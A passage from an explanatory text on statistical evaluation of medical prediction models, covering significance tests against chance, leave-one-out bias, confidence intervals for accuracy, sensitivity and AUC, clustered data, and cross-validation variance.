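Net benefit does not include the burden of running the model. At a net benefit of 0.029, the clinic has to run the model on about 34 patients to gain the equivalent of one true positive without false positives. That is worthwhile if the model uses records the clinic already holds, but perhaps not if every patient needs an invasive test first.

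## Testing whether a result beats chance

A classifier that tosses a fair coin for each patient has an expected accuracy of 50%. On a test set of 20 patients, however, it will be right for at least 14 (70%) about 6% of the time. The no-skill scores calculated earlier are averages over many samples, and the score on one small sample can be far from the average. The standard deviation of the coin's accuracy is √(0.25/n), which is 11 percentage points for 20 patients, 5.6 for 80 and 3.5 for 200.

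Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, showed the same thing with real classifiers. They generated 100 data sets of pure noise, split each into two arbitrary classes, and ran three common types of classifier on them. With fewer than 100 samples, some cross-validated accuracies reached 70%. Changing the number of folds or repeating the cross-validation 20 times barely reduced the spread of accuracies.

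### The binomial test

On a held-out test set, the model is already fixed and each patient is a separate trial. If the model has a probability p₀ of being right about any patient, the probability that it gets at least z of n patients right is

P = Σ C(n, i) p₀ⁱ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = z to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i patients from n. With p₀ set to the no-skill accuracy, P is the p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a score at least this high. Researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 5%. Combrisson and Jerbi calculated the accuracy a classifier has to exceed when the classes are equal in size:

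| Test cases | Threshold at the 5% level | Fewest correct to pass it | Threshold at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 15 | 75% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 26 | 67.5% |
| 80 | 58.75% | 48 | 62.5% |
| 100 | 58% | 59 | 62% |
| 200 | 56% | 113 | 58% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 269 | 55.2% |

They describe these values as minimum accuracies, but a score must exceed the threshold to be significant at the 0.05 level. Getting 14 of 20 right has a p-value of 0.058.

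The 5% level applies to one test. If a researcher tries 20 useless classifiers, each on its own test set, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

When the classes are unequal, p₀ should be the accuracy of the majority rule. If 90 of 100 patients are healthy, that rule is 90% accurate, so p₀ = 0.9. The p-value is then 0.058 for 95 correct answers and 0.024 for 96, so a model needs at least 96 to beat the majority rule at the 5% level. Using p₀ = 0.5 would make 59 correct answers look significant, even though calling every patient healthy gets 90 right.

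This calculation treats 90% as the majority rule's long-run accuracy. McNemar's test compares the model with the rule more directly, counting only the patients on whom they disagree, which are those the model flags as ill. If the model classifies 96 patients correctly by flagging seven of the ten ill patients and one healthy person, it is right on seven of the eight disagreements. A fair coin would do at least that well 3.5% of the time. If the model reaches 96 by flagging all ten ill patients and four healthy people, that probability is 9%, which is not significant.

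### The permutation test

A permutation test needs no formula for the distribution of chance scores. The analyst produces that distribution by breaking the link between patients and diagnoses:

1. Run the whole analysis on the real data and record the score, such as the AUC.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the patients, leaving every patient's measurements unchanged.
3. Rerun every step that uses the diagnoses, including feature selection (the choice of predictors), tuning, fitting and scoring.
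4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 m times, and count the number of shuffled scores, b, that equal or exceed the real one.
5. Calculate p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If 19 of 999 shuffled scores match or beat the real one, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The formula adds 1 to both counts to include the real arrangement, which is just one more random arrangement if the diagnoses are unrelated to the measurements. Without this addition, p would be zero whenever no shuffle matched or beat the real score. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that many software packages report p-values of zero, even though trying every possible arrangement could never give zero, because the real one is among them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected formula is exact when the shuffles all differ from one another and from the real arrangement.

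The number of shuffles limits how small p can be. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) uses 200, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. *Identification of post-COVID-19 symptoms using brain structural MRI features* (2025) uses 1,000 and applies a stricter significance level of 0.05/8, or about 0.006, because it tests several hypotheses on the same data. No result could have met that level with 99 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.01.

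Step 3 takes the most computing time, so analysts are tempted to shorten it. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation, which chooses the features and settings through an inner round of cross-validation within each training set. Analysts must repeat that inner round for each shuffle, because a search through many features will find some that match even shuffled diagnoses. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) measures the difference on the Depresjon data set. Repeating the selection for each shuffle raised the average chance score by 0.044 and the 95th percentile of chance scores from 0.676 to 0.715. A model scoring 0.70 would therefore have passed the shortened test but failed the full one. The actual model scored well above both limits, so its p-value did not change.

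A version that needs much less computation keeps the model's predictions and shuffles only the diagnoses used to score them. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) does this 10,000 times within each test fold and notes that the method does not re-estimate the variability from training. It suits a held-out test set, where evaluation involves no further training.

### What the null hypothesis leaves out

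A permutation test's null hypothesis is that the diagnoses are unrelated to the measurements. A model can be less accurate than the majority rule, which calls everyone healthy, even when the test rejects this hypothesis. Shuffling the diagnoses while keeping the predictions of the clinic's model fixed would give an average accuracy of 82.85%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The model's actual accuracy of 89.5% is about 14 standard deviations above that average, but lower than the majority rule's.

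A small p-value also does not show which information the model used. In the ADHD contest, a classifier that detected only participants' sex from their brain scans could have passed a permutation test.

When each person contributes several recordings, the analyst also has to shuffle the labels by person, because one person's recordings resemble one another and share a diagnosis. Suppose 20 people, ten of them ill, each contribute 50 recordings. If the analyst shuffles the 1,000 labels separately, the chance scores vary as if there were 1,000 independent patients, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, and an accuracy of 55% looks highly significant. But if the model classifies all of a person's recordings the same way, 55% means it was right about only 11 of the 20 people.

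The analyst should therefore shuffle diagnoses between people and give all of a person's recordings the same shuffled label. With very few people, there are few possible arrangements. Three ill and three healthy people allow only 20, so p cannot fall below 0.05, however many recordings each person provides.

### Why cross-validation upsets the binomial test

The binomial formula assumes that the predictions are independent, but cross-validated predictions are not, because they come from models with overlapping training sets. Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, measured the effect of this dependence by classifying random data 10,000 times under each of several schemes. A sound test at the 5% level should give a significant result in about 5% of these data sets.

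| Cross-validation scheme | Significant by binomial test | Significant by permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8–10% | 4% |
| 10-fold, repeated 10 times | 7% | 5% |
| 5-fold, repeated 10 times | 4–5% | 5% |
| 2-fold, repeated 10 times | 0–1% | 5% |

The binomial test can produce significant results too often or too rarely on random data. Noirhomme and colleagues suggest that dependence between predictions widens the spread of chance scores, while repeating the cross-validation and averaging the results narrows it. The error also depends on the type of classifier and the number of features. With a support vector machine, leave-one-out cross-validation and 40 features, the test gave a significant result in 13% of the random data sets, but with 10,000 features it did so in only 2%.

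Counting the repeats as extra patients can make a result look more significant than it is. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* describes a test of this on simulated brain scans. A binomial test that counted each of 15 test blocks once produced no significant results in 1,000 data sets. When the analysis tested each block ten times and counted every repeat as a new trial, it greatly overstated significance.

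The choice of test can affect what doctors conclude about a patient. Noirhomme and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 16 people with severe brain damage, whom researchers had asked to answer questions by concentrating on one of four spoken words. Following this instruction would suggest that a patient was conscious. Three patients' results were significant in a binomial test, with accuracies of 50%, 50% and 57% against a chance level of 25%. In a permutation test, their p-values were 0.06, 0.08 and 0.03, so only one result remained significant.

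In *From pronounced to imagined*, Alonso-Vázquez, Mendoza-Montoya and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to try to tell which of two words a volunteer was imagining. With 80 trials per volunteer and five-fold cross-validation, the binomial threshold was 58.75%. Retraining the model 500 times on shuffled labels gave a stricter threshold of 64.10%, which they adopted.

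Combrisson and Jerbi found the two kinds of threshold much closer together in their own noise simulations, but acknowledge that the binomial formula can mislead when used with cross-validation on fewer than about 100 samples. Noirhomme and colleagues consider the binomial test valid when there is a separate test set.

### When leave-one-out lowers the chance level

Cross-validation can also change the average score of a useless model. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests a model on each patient after training it on all the others. Suppose there are 10 cases and 10 controls, and the model always predicts the more common class in its training data. When a case is left out, 9 cases and 10 controls remain, so the model predicts "control". When a control is left out, cases are in the majority and the model predicts "case". It is therefore wrong for all 20 patients, a result that tossing a coin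 would produce about once in a million attempts.

Predicting the training prevalence fails in the same way. Each case gets a probability of 9/19, or 47%, and each control gets 10/19, or 53%. Every control therefore ranks above every case, and the AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. The Brier score rises only from 0.25 to 0.277.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this problem distributional bias. With N patients and a prevalence of π, the prevalence among the remaining patients is (πN − 1)/(N − 1) when a case is left out and πN/(N − 1) when a control is left out, so it is always lower by 1/(N − 1) for cases. Many models pull their predictions towards the training average, especially when the predictors contain little information, and this slightly lowers the probabilities they give to cases relative to controls. Even a small difference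 lowers an AUC calculated from the pooled predictions, because the AUC depends only on their order. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) had already attributed biased AUCs to pooling predictions from different rounds.

Austin and colleagues measured the bias from leave-one-out cross-validation on random data, where a fair evaluation would give an average AUC of 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour method both averaged 0.48. Regularization, which keeps a model's coefficients small to prevent overfitting, made the bias worse by pulling predictions closer to the average. With strong regularization, the AUC of logistic regression was 0. A researcher who uses leave-one-out to choose the amount of regularization may therefore choose too little.

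Leaving out several patients at a time reduces the bias but may not remove it. Stratification, which keeps the share of cases the same in every fold, works only if the numbers divide exactly. With five patients per fold, the AUC on random data averaged 0.50 when 20% of patients were cases, because each fold could contain exactly one case. When 10% were cases, the AUC stayed below 0.45.

Their remedy, rebalanced leave-one-out, removes one more patient from each training set, chosen at random from those with the opposite label to the test patient. In the example with 10 cases and 10 controls, every model would then train on 9 cases and 9 controls, so the prevalence would be the same each time. This restored the average AUC on random data to 0.50, though each model trained on one fewer patient.

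On 49 public data sets, each cut to 50 records, rebalancing raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. The AUC of published clinical models rose much less, from 0.692 to 0.697 for preterm birth, from 0.817 to 0.833 for side effects of cancer immunotherapy, and from 0.796 to 0.817 for one of two models of chronic fatigue syndrome. The bias has less effect on models that rank patients well, because their predictions depend less on the training average.

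A permutation test that reruns leave-one-out reproduces the bias in its shuffled scores, so the p-value remains valid. But a paper could then report a significant result for a model with an AUC of 0.50. If the shuffled AUCs average 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.13, as in the logistic regression simulations, a real AUC of 0.50 is about two standard deviations above the shuffled average. Rebalancing makes both the AUC and the p-value easier to interpret.

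*Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* interprets its models' below-chance scores as an absence of skill. It explains that reversing the predictions would not be legitimate in this case. The models were well above 50% accurate on their training data, so a forecaster would have had no reason to reverse them before seeing the test outcomes.

### A result that did not hold up

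Mari, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, recorded EEG from 62 people as they looked at photographs of faces and of scenes showing hands or feet. Half of each kind depicted pain. The researchers trained a separate model for each of three tasks, then tested the models on new recordings from 27 of the same people, made at least six weeks later.

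| Task | Cross-validated accuracy | Accuracy at the second session | Average 5% threshold | People above their threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or scene | 77.9% | 66.1% | 55.2% | 24 of 27 |
| Painful or neutral scene | 61.2% | 50.3% | 56.5% | 2 of 27 |
| Painful or neutral face | 66.6% | 52.8% | 57.3% | 3 of 27 |

The models for pain looked promising in cross-validation but failed on the new recordings. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory had a similar result. Mari, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, trained models on data from 40 people and tested them on data from 51 new people and 25 returning ones. The models distinguished faces from scenes but not painful images from neutral ones.

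A likely cause of the drop is that the researchers chose the features and settings that gave the best cross-validated accuracy, then reported that same accuracy. A significance test on the final score alone would not have detected this. Sample size does not explain the drop, because the 2025 development data contained about 7,500 recordings for each pain task, and with that many independent trials, an accuracy of 51% would be significant.

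The conclusion that the models did not exceed chance also depends on how chance is defined. Mari and colleagues calculated a binomial threshold for each person and tested whether the average accuracy exceeded the average threshold. An average over 27 people varies much less than one person's score, so this test is stricter than comparing the average with 50%. For painful faces, the accuracy was 3.7 standard errors above 50%, based on the published mean and standard deviation. For painful scenes, the accuracy was indistinguishable from 50%, but the AUC was 0.554, or 4.6 standard errors above 0.5. The recordings therefore probably contained a small amount of information about pain, but far too little to classify individual recordings.

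Averaged over the 62 people, brain responses to painful and neutral images also differed significantly. In *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021) warn that testing a classifier's accuracy can be a less sensitive way to detect a difference between groups than a statistical test designed for the purpose. The groups may therefore differ even if a classifier fails to beat chance.

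### Beating chance and being useful

A p-value depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the effect. With 10,000 patients, half of them ill, a model that is right 51% of the time is better than chance by a statistically significant margin. It would still misclassify 4,900 people, which is too many for clinical use.

du Bois, Korik and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, set a separate standard for usefulness. They asked 42 patients to imagine one of two movements and tried to identify the movement from EEG. The patients were unresponsive, minimally conscious or locked in, which means conscious but almost completely paralysed. Decoding was significantly better than chance in 73.8% of them. For 90 trials, an accuracy of 60% is enough for significance at the 5% level, but someone answering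 yes/no questions at that accuracy would be misunderstood four times in ten. The researchers used 70% as their threshold for usable control.

Diagnosis remained unreliable even when decoding was good. Combining predictions from the EEG results with predictions from bedside assessments improved balanced accuracy from 55% to only 62%. The method correctly identified more of the minimally conscious patients (69%, up from 39%) but fewer of the locked-in patients (67%, down from 78%), so it misdiagnosed a third of the people who were fully conscious.

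## Putting a confidence interval on results from a held-out test set

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a model's true score, the one it would get on an unlimited number of similar patients. A test against chance shows only whether the model does better than guessing. The coverage of a method for computing intervals is the percentage of test sets for which the interval contains the true score. A sound method for 95% intervals has coverage of about 95%. If coverage is well below that, the intervals make results look more certain than they are.

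### Three intervals for accuracy

Suppose a finished model classifies 45 of 50 held-out patients correctly, an accuracy of 90%. Most textbooks start with the Wald interval. If a is the observed accuracy and n the number of patients, it is

a ± 1.96 √[a(1 − a)/n].

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how much accuracy varies from one test set to another. Here it is 4.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 81.7% to 98.3%.

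The Wald formula calculates the standard error as if the observed accuracy were the true one. The Wald interval around an observed accuracy of 90% therefore includes 98%. But if the true accuracy were 98%, the standard error would be only 2.0 points, and a result of 90% would be four standard errors too low.

The Wilson interval excludes such values. It contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error recalculated for each. Solving for the two limits gives

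[a + 1.92/n ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n).

The effect is similar to adding about four patients to the test set, two classified correctly and two incorrectly, which moves the centre of the interval towards 50%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the true accuracy at which a model would get 45 or more patients right only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which it would get 45 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. The interval's coverage is always at least 95%, but it is usually a little wider than necessary.

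| Method | 45 of 50 correct | 50 of 50 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 81.7% to 98.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 78.6% to 95.7% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 78.2% to 96.7% | 92.9% to 100% |

When every answer is correct, the Wald interval for accuracy shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get every patient right in a test set of 50 about 8% of the time.

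The choice of method matters less in large samples. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX classified 710 of the 894 women awaiting surgery correctly, which gives a Wilson interval of 76.6% to 81.9%. Van Calster and colleagues used the bootstrap instead and published an interval of 77% to 82%.

### Sensitivity depends on fewer patients

The same formulas work for any proportion, but n has to be the number of patients in its denominator. Sensitivity uses only patients with the event. The clinic tested its model on 1,000 patients, but only 50 of them were ill:

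| Measure | Patients counted | Estimate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 895 of 1,000 | 89.5% | 87.4% to 91.3% |
| Specificity | 855 of 950 | 90.0% | 87.9% to 91.7% |
| Sensitivity | 40 of 50 | 80.0% | 67.0% to 88.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 40 of 135 | 29.6% | 22.6% to 37.8% |

The model may therefore miss anywhere from one in nine ill patients to one in three. Reporting an interval only for accuracy would hide this uncertainty.

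In the UK hospitals, ADNEX detected 41 of 46 cancers, a sensitivity of 89.1%. Its sensitivity among the women awaiting surgery was 95.4%. The Wilson interval for the UK figure runs from 77.0% to 95.3%, so chance could explain most or all of the difference.

### The percentile bootstrap

Measures such as F1 and the Matthews correlation are not simple proportions, so the Wilson formula does not apply to them. The percentile bootstrap works for almost any measure:

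1. Draw n patients at random from the n in the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the measure from these patients' predictions and outcomes.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Van Calster and colleagues repeated the draw 1,000 times for ADNEX. The analyst never refits the model, so the calculation usually takes seconds.

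### The Brier score and the AUC

The Brier score is an average of squared errors, so its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of those errors. Suppose the clinic had decided before the test to predict 29.6% for patients the model flags and 1.2% for those it clears. The Brier score would then be 0.038. The squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.137, so the standard error is 0.137/√1,000 = 0.0043, and the interval runs from 0.030 to 0.046.

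This interval depends heavily on the ten ill patients whom the model cleared, who account for about a quarter of the total squared error. The formula is unreliable when a test set contains only a handful of events, because the number of ill patients the model clears can easily double or halve by chance.

For the AUC, Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published the usual method in 1988. For each case, the analyst calculates the share of controls that the model ranks below it, and for each control, the share of cases ranked above it. Both sets of shares average to the AUC. The standard error is

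√(V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀),

where V₁ is the variance of the shares for the n₁ cases and V₀ is the variance for the n₀ controls.

In the ROC example with seven patients, the three cases have shares of 1, 3/4 and 2/4, with a variance of 0.0625. The four controls have shares of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.102. The standard error is √(0.0625/3 + 0.102/4) = 0.215, so the interval is 0.75 ± 0.42, or 0.33 to 1.17, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. Calculating the interval on the logit scale and converting back keeps it below 1 and gives 0.24 to 0.97. This interval is so wide that we learn almost nothing about the model from the seven patients. For the 894 women, the bootstrap interval for ADNEX's AUC was 0.89 to 0.93.

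The formula divides by the number of cases and the number of controls separately, so adding thousands of healthy patients cannot make up for having few ill ones.

### How often the intervals contain the true score

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of these methods on realistic data. They used 12 tasks that involve classifying medical images and 12 that involve outlining organs or tumours, with 19 trained models for each group. For each model and task, they built a smooth version of the real results and treated it as the truth. They then drew up to 10,000 artificial test sets of each size from it and counted how many of the intervals contained the true score.

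For accuracy, the Wilson interval had a median coverage close to 95% even with ten images. The percentile bootstrap reached 91%, and the BCa bootstrap, which adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew, reached 88%. The differences mattered only for test sets of fewer than about 25 images. The Wald interval did poorly, and the Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage was consistently above 95%. A small test set provides little information even when coverage is good. With ten images, the typical interval for a classification measure was about 50 percentage points wide.

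Other measures needed more data than accuracy did. With the percentile bootstrap, coverage reached about 94% for accuracy with 50 images, but balanced accuracy needed about three times as many. For coverage of at least 92.5%, the AUC typically needed about 25 images and balanced accuracy about 50. Getting a narrow interval took far more data, with about 1,000 images needed for an interval five points wide around balanced accuracy and more for the AUC.

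André and colleagues consider the percentile bootstrap the most robust choice across measures. The BCa bootstrap, the default in the Python library SciPy, was better for the AUC and F1 in small samples but failed badly for medians. The "basic" bootstrap, which flips the percentile interval around the observed score, was usually the worst. No method worked well when one class was rare. With 50 images, all of the percentile bootstrap's serious failures for accuracy occurred on unbalanced data sets, as did 18 of its 23 serious failures for balanced accuracy.

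Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, is much more critical of the percentile bootstrap. Anglin simulated classifiers that label texts, such as a therapist's remarks, and focused on small samples and high scores. When the true score was 95% and the sample contained 10 texts, the Wald interval included the true score in 40% of simulations and the percentile bootstrap interval in 38%. With 20 texts, both included it in 66%.

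The Wald and bootstrap intervals can miss the true accuracy because they shrink to a single point when the classifier gets every text right. A classifier that is right 95% of the time gets all ten texts right in 60% of samples. The Wald interval is then 100% to 100%, and so is the bootstrap interval, because resampling ten correct answers can only produce correct answers. Both intervals exclude the true value of 95%.

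The two studies are compatible because André and colleagues report the median over many models, most of which were not almost perfect. A clinical evaluation can resemble Anglin's extreme case, because a test set of 400 patients may contain only 20 with the disease, and those 20 determine the sensitivity.

Anglin recommends the Agresti-Coull interval for proportions, which adds two correct and two incorrect answers to the data, then applies the Wald formula. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals also did well. For F1, Anglin proposes adding one observation to each cell of the 2×2 table before bootstrapping. In simulations where 10% of texts belonged to the class of interest, this adjustment brought coverage to about 95% in almost all conditions. The ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage with samples of 30 to 100 texts.

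### Several records from the same patient

All the intervals so far assume independent observations, but records from the same patient resemble one another. A test set of 500 images, ten from each of 50 patients, therefore provides less information than 500 images from 500 different patients.

The design effect measures the loss. With m records per patient, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between patients. If ρ is 0, the images are as good as independent. If ρ is 1, the model gets either all or none of a patient's images right, and the nine extra images add nothing.

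With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 images carry as much information as 500/5.5, or about 91, independent ones. If the model classifies 450 of them correctly, the Wilson interval with n = 500 is 87% to 92%. With n = 91, it is 82% to 95%, more than twice as wide.

Anglin tested this correction on simulated people who each contributed about 30 texts, with a true score of 90% and ρ of about 0.1. When the texts were treated as independent, the intervals contained the true score only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, using the effective sample size raised the coverage of the Agresti-Coull interval to 93.0%. A further correction, for estimating the variation from a small number of people, raised it to 94.7%. That correction is minor with 50 people, but with five it halves the effective sample size again.

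An analyst who prefers the bootstrap should resample patients instead of individual records. The first version of this method draws patients at random and keeps all their records, while the second also draws records at random within each chosen patient. With Anglin's small-sample adjustment, for 20 people with about 30 texts each, the first version's intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time and the second version's 94.7%. With about three texts each, the first version was accurate enough and gave narrower intervals than the second.

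Recruiting more patients is therefore better than collecting more records from each. In Anglin's calculations, again with a score of 90% and ρ = 0.1, 400 texts from 40 people gave an interval of ±4.3 percentage points, while 400 texts from eight people gave ±9.3.

### Comparing two models on the same patients

Two models tested on the same patients tend to misclassify the same ones, and an interval for the difference between their scores should account for this. Suppose model A classifies 450 of 500 patients correctly and model B 435. Their separate Wilson intervals, 87.1% to 92.3% and 83.8% to 89.7%, overlap, but this doesn't establish that the difference is due to chance, because neither interval accounts for the errors the models share.

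The analyst needs to know how often the models disagree. If b patients are classified correctly only by A, and c only by B, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n.

With b = 20 and c = 5, the difference is 3.0 points and the standard error is 0.99, so the interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points. Model A is probably better. Treating the two results as if they came from different patients would have given an interval of −1.0 to 7.0 points.

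To compare two models' Brier scores, the analyst subtracts one model's squared error from the other's for each patient and uses the standard deviation of these differences to calculate a paired confidence interval. The clinic's model scored 0.038 (0.030 to 0.046), and predicting 5% for everyone scored 0.0475 (0.035 to 0.060). These intervals overlap, but the paired interval for the model's improvement of 0.0095 is 0.0042 to 0.0148, which excludes zero, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

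An analyst comparing the AUCs of two models can extend DeLong's method to allow for the correlation between the models, or bootstrap the difference in AUC. Each bootstrap sample must include the same patients for both models.

### How many patients to test

Before collecting data, researchers can work out how many patients they need for an interval of a given width. Anglin's table for the Agresti-Coull interval gives the number of observations in the denominator. For sensitivity, these are patients with the event. If 5% of patients are ill, as in the clinic, the total has to be 20 times larger:

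| Expected sensitivity | Ill patients for ±5 points | Total patients | Ill patients for ±2.5 points | Total patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 245 | 4,900 | 983 | 19,660 |
| 90% | 145 | 2,900 | 562 | 11,240 |
| 95% | 93 | 1,860 | 314 | 6,280 |

Halving the width takes roughly four times as many patients, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n.

Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to include at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, based on the precision of the AUC and calibration measures. If sensitivity is 90%, its confidence interval is about ±6 percentage points with 100 ill patients and ±4 with 200. Newer methods calculate the sample size needed for a particular model and setting. Comparing the calibration of two models often takes more data.

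### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval from a held-out test set describes the performance of one fitted model. Training the same type of model on another sample of patients would produce a different model with a different score, and the interval doesn't include this variation. The interval is appropriate for a hospital buying a finished product, but not for a researcher who claims that one training method is better than another.

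The confidence interval also doesn't account for model selection. If a team tries 20 models on one test set and reports the best, both the score and its interval probably overstate that model's performance.

The formulas also assume that future patients will resemble those in the test set. Among the women awaiting surgery, the Wilson interval for ADNEX's positive predictive value was 68% to 75%, but in the UK hospitals, where cancer was much rarer, the value was 22.4%. Van Calster and colleagues note that patients, measurement procedures and treatments also change over time. Adding patients from the same hospital would narrow the interval but wouldn't make it more relevant elsewhere. To measure the variation between hospitals, researchers need results from several of them, which they can combine in a meta-analysis.

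### What papers report and what the FDA asks for

Many papers give no interval. White and colleagues extracted about 214,000 AUC values from PubMed abstracts, plus 92,529 confidence limits for AUCs. Each interval has two limits, so only about one AUC in five came with an interval, although some papers may have given theirs in the main text. André and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found medical imaging papers often report performance without any measure of variability. In an informal search of psychology papers on large language models, Anglin found that fewer than half gave a confidence interval or standard error for their performance measures.

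The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what a company should submit to market a medical device that uses AI. In the section on labelling, the FDA asks for confidence intervals with all performance estimates. This goes further than Van Calster and colleagues, who recommend intervals where possible but make an exception for measures of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, because researchers disagree about whether intervals are appropriate there.

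The FDA document is a draft and its recommendations are not binding, although André and colleagues describe the agency's request as a requirement. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The draft also addresses some of the uncertainty that an interval leaves out. It calls for companies to describe any repeated measurements in their data and report performance by patient group, site and equipment used. It states that data from a single site are generally not enough to show that the test patients represent the device's intended patients, and that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

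## Putting a confidence interval on cross-validated results

A clinic with 200 patients cannot spare many of them for a held-out test set. Ten-fold cross-validation predicts each patient's outcome with a model that was not trained on that patient. If 160 predictions are correct, the accuracy is 80%, and the Wilson formula for a held-out test set would give an interval of 74% to 85%. But the predictions came from ten different models, none of which the clinic will use, and each patient helped to train nine of them.

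### Which model the score describes

After cross-validation, the team fits a final model to all 200 patients. Doctors want to know how accurate that model is, while a researcher comparing methods wants to know how accurate models built this way would be on average if each were trained on a new sample of 200 patients.

Cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted the same way to different samples from the population better than it estimates the error of the final model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved this for ordinary linear regression. They showed that, for fixed predictor values, the cross-validated error is independent of the fitted model's true error. If chance variation in the outcomes produces an unusually bad model, the cross-validated error is therefore no more likely than usual to be high.

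The distinction often matters little in practice. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) report in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* that the two quantities are nearly equal for many simple models but can differ substantially for flexible ones, such as random forests with many predictors. Either way, ten-fold cross-validation on 200 patients scores models trained on 180, so it slightly underestimates the performance of any method that improves with more data.

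Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, propose a way to estimate the performance of one specific model. They train it on part of the data, test it on the rest, and combine the result with the average from many other random splits. Suppose the model has an AUC of 0.76 on its own small test set, with a standard error of 0.08. The other splits average 0.82, and the true AUCs of models trained on different splits have a standard deviation of about 0.03. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives 0.81, which is close to the average of the other splits because the model's own test result is noisy.

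In simulations with 150 observations, this estimate was at least about as accurate as the better of its two components, but the 95% intervals for the AUC contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The method also estimates the performance of a model trained on part of the data, so a team that refits the model to all the data still has no direct estimate of the final model's performance.

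### Why the fold scores are not independent

In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds. Each patient is in the training data for nine folds and the test data for the tenth, so one unusual patient can affect all ten scores. This dependence made the binomial test unreliable.

Suppose each of K fold scores has a variance of σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their mean is

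σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

With ten folds and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between fold scores, the variance of the mean score is 0.19σ², where σ² is the variance of a single fold's score. An analyst who assumes independence would divide the observed variance of the fold scores by 10. Because the scores are correlated, that observed variance averages only (1 − ρ)σ², or 0.9σ², so the analyst would estimate 0.09σ² and get a standard error 31% too small.

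The analyst cannot simply estimate ρ from the ten scores, because if the shared patients raise every score by three points, the spread of the scores stays the same. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can estimate the variance without bias for every distribution of data. The variance depends on three quantities: the variance of a single patient's error, the covariance between errors in the same fold, and the covariance between errors in different folds. One run of cross-validation is not enough to separate them. The theorem still allows methods that are approximately right for many kinds of data, or that tend to make the interval too wide rather than too narrow.

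Bates and colleagues simulated 90 patients with 1,000 predictors, only four of which mattered, and fitted a logistic regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Intervals that ignored the dependence missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. To reach 10%, the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

### Why the standard deviation across folds is not a standard error

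Many papers report a cross-validated result as a mean plus or minus the standard deviation across folds. That standard deviation measures how much the score varies from one fold to another, which depends mainly on the size of the folds. If a model is 80% accurate on 200 patients, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 8.9 percentage points across ten folds of 20 patients, but about 6.3 points across five folds of 40. The apparent uncertainty falls by nearly a third, even though the number of patients is the same.

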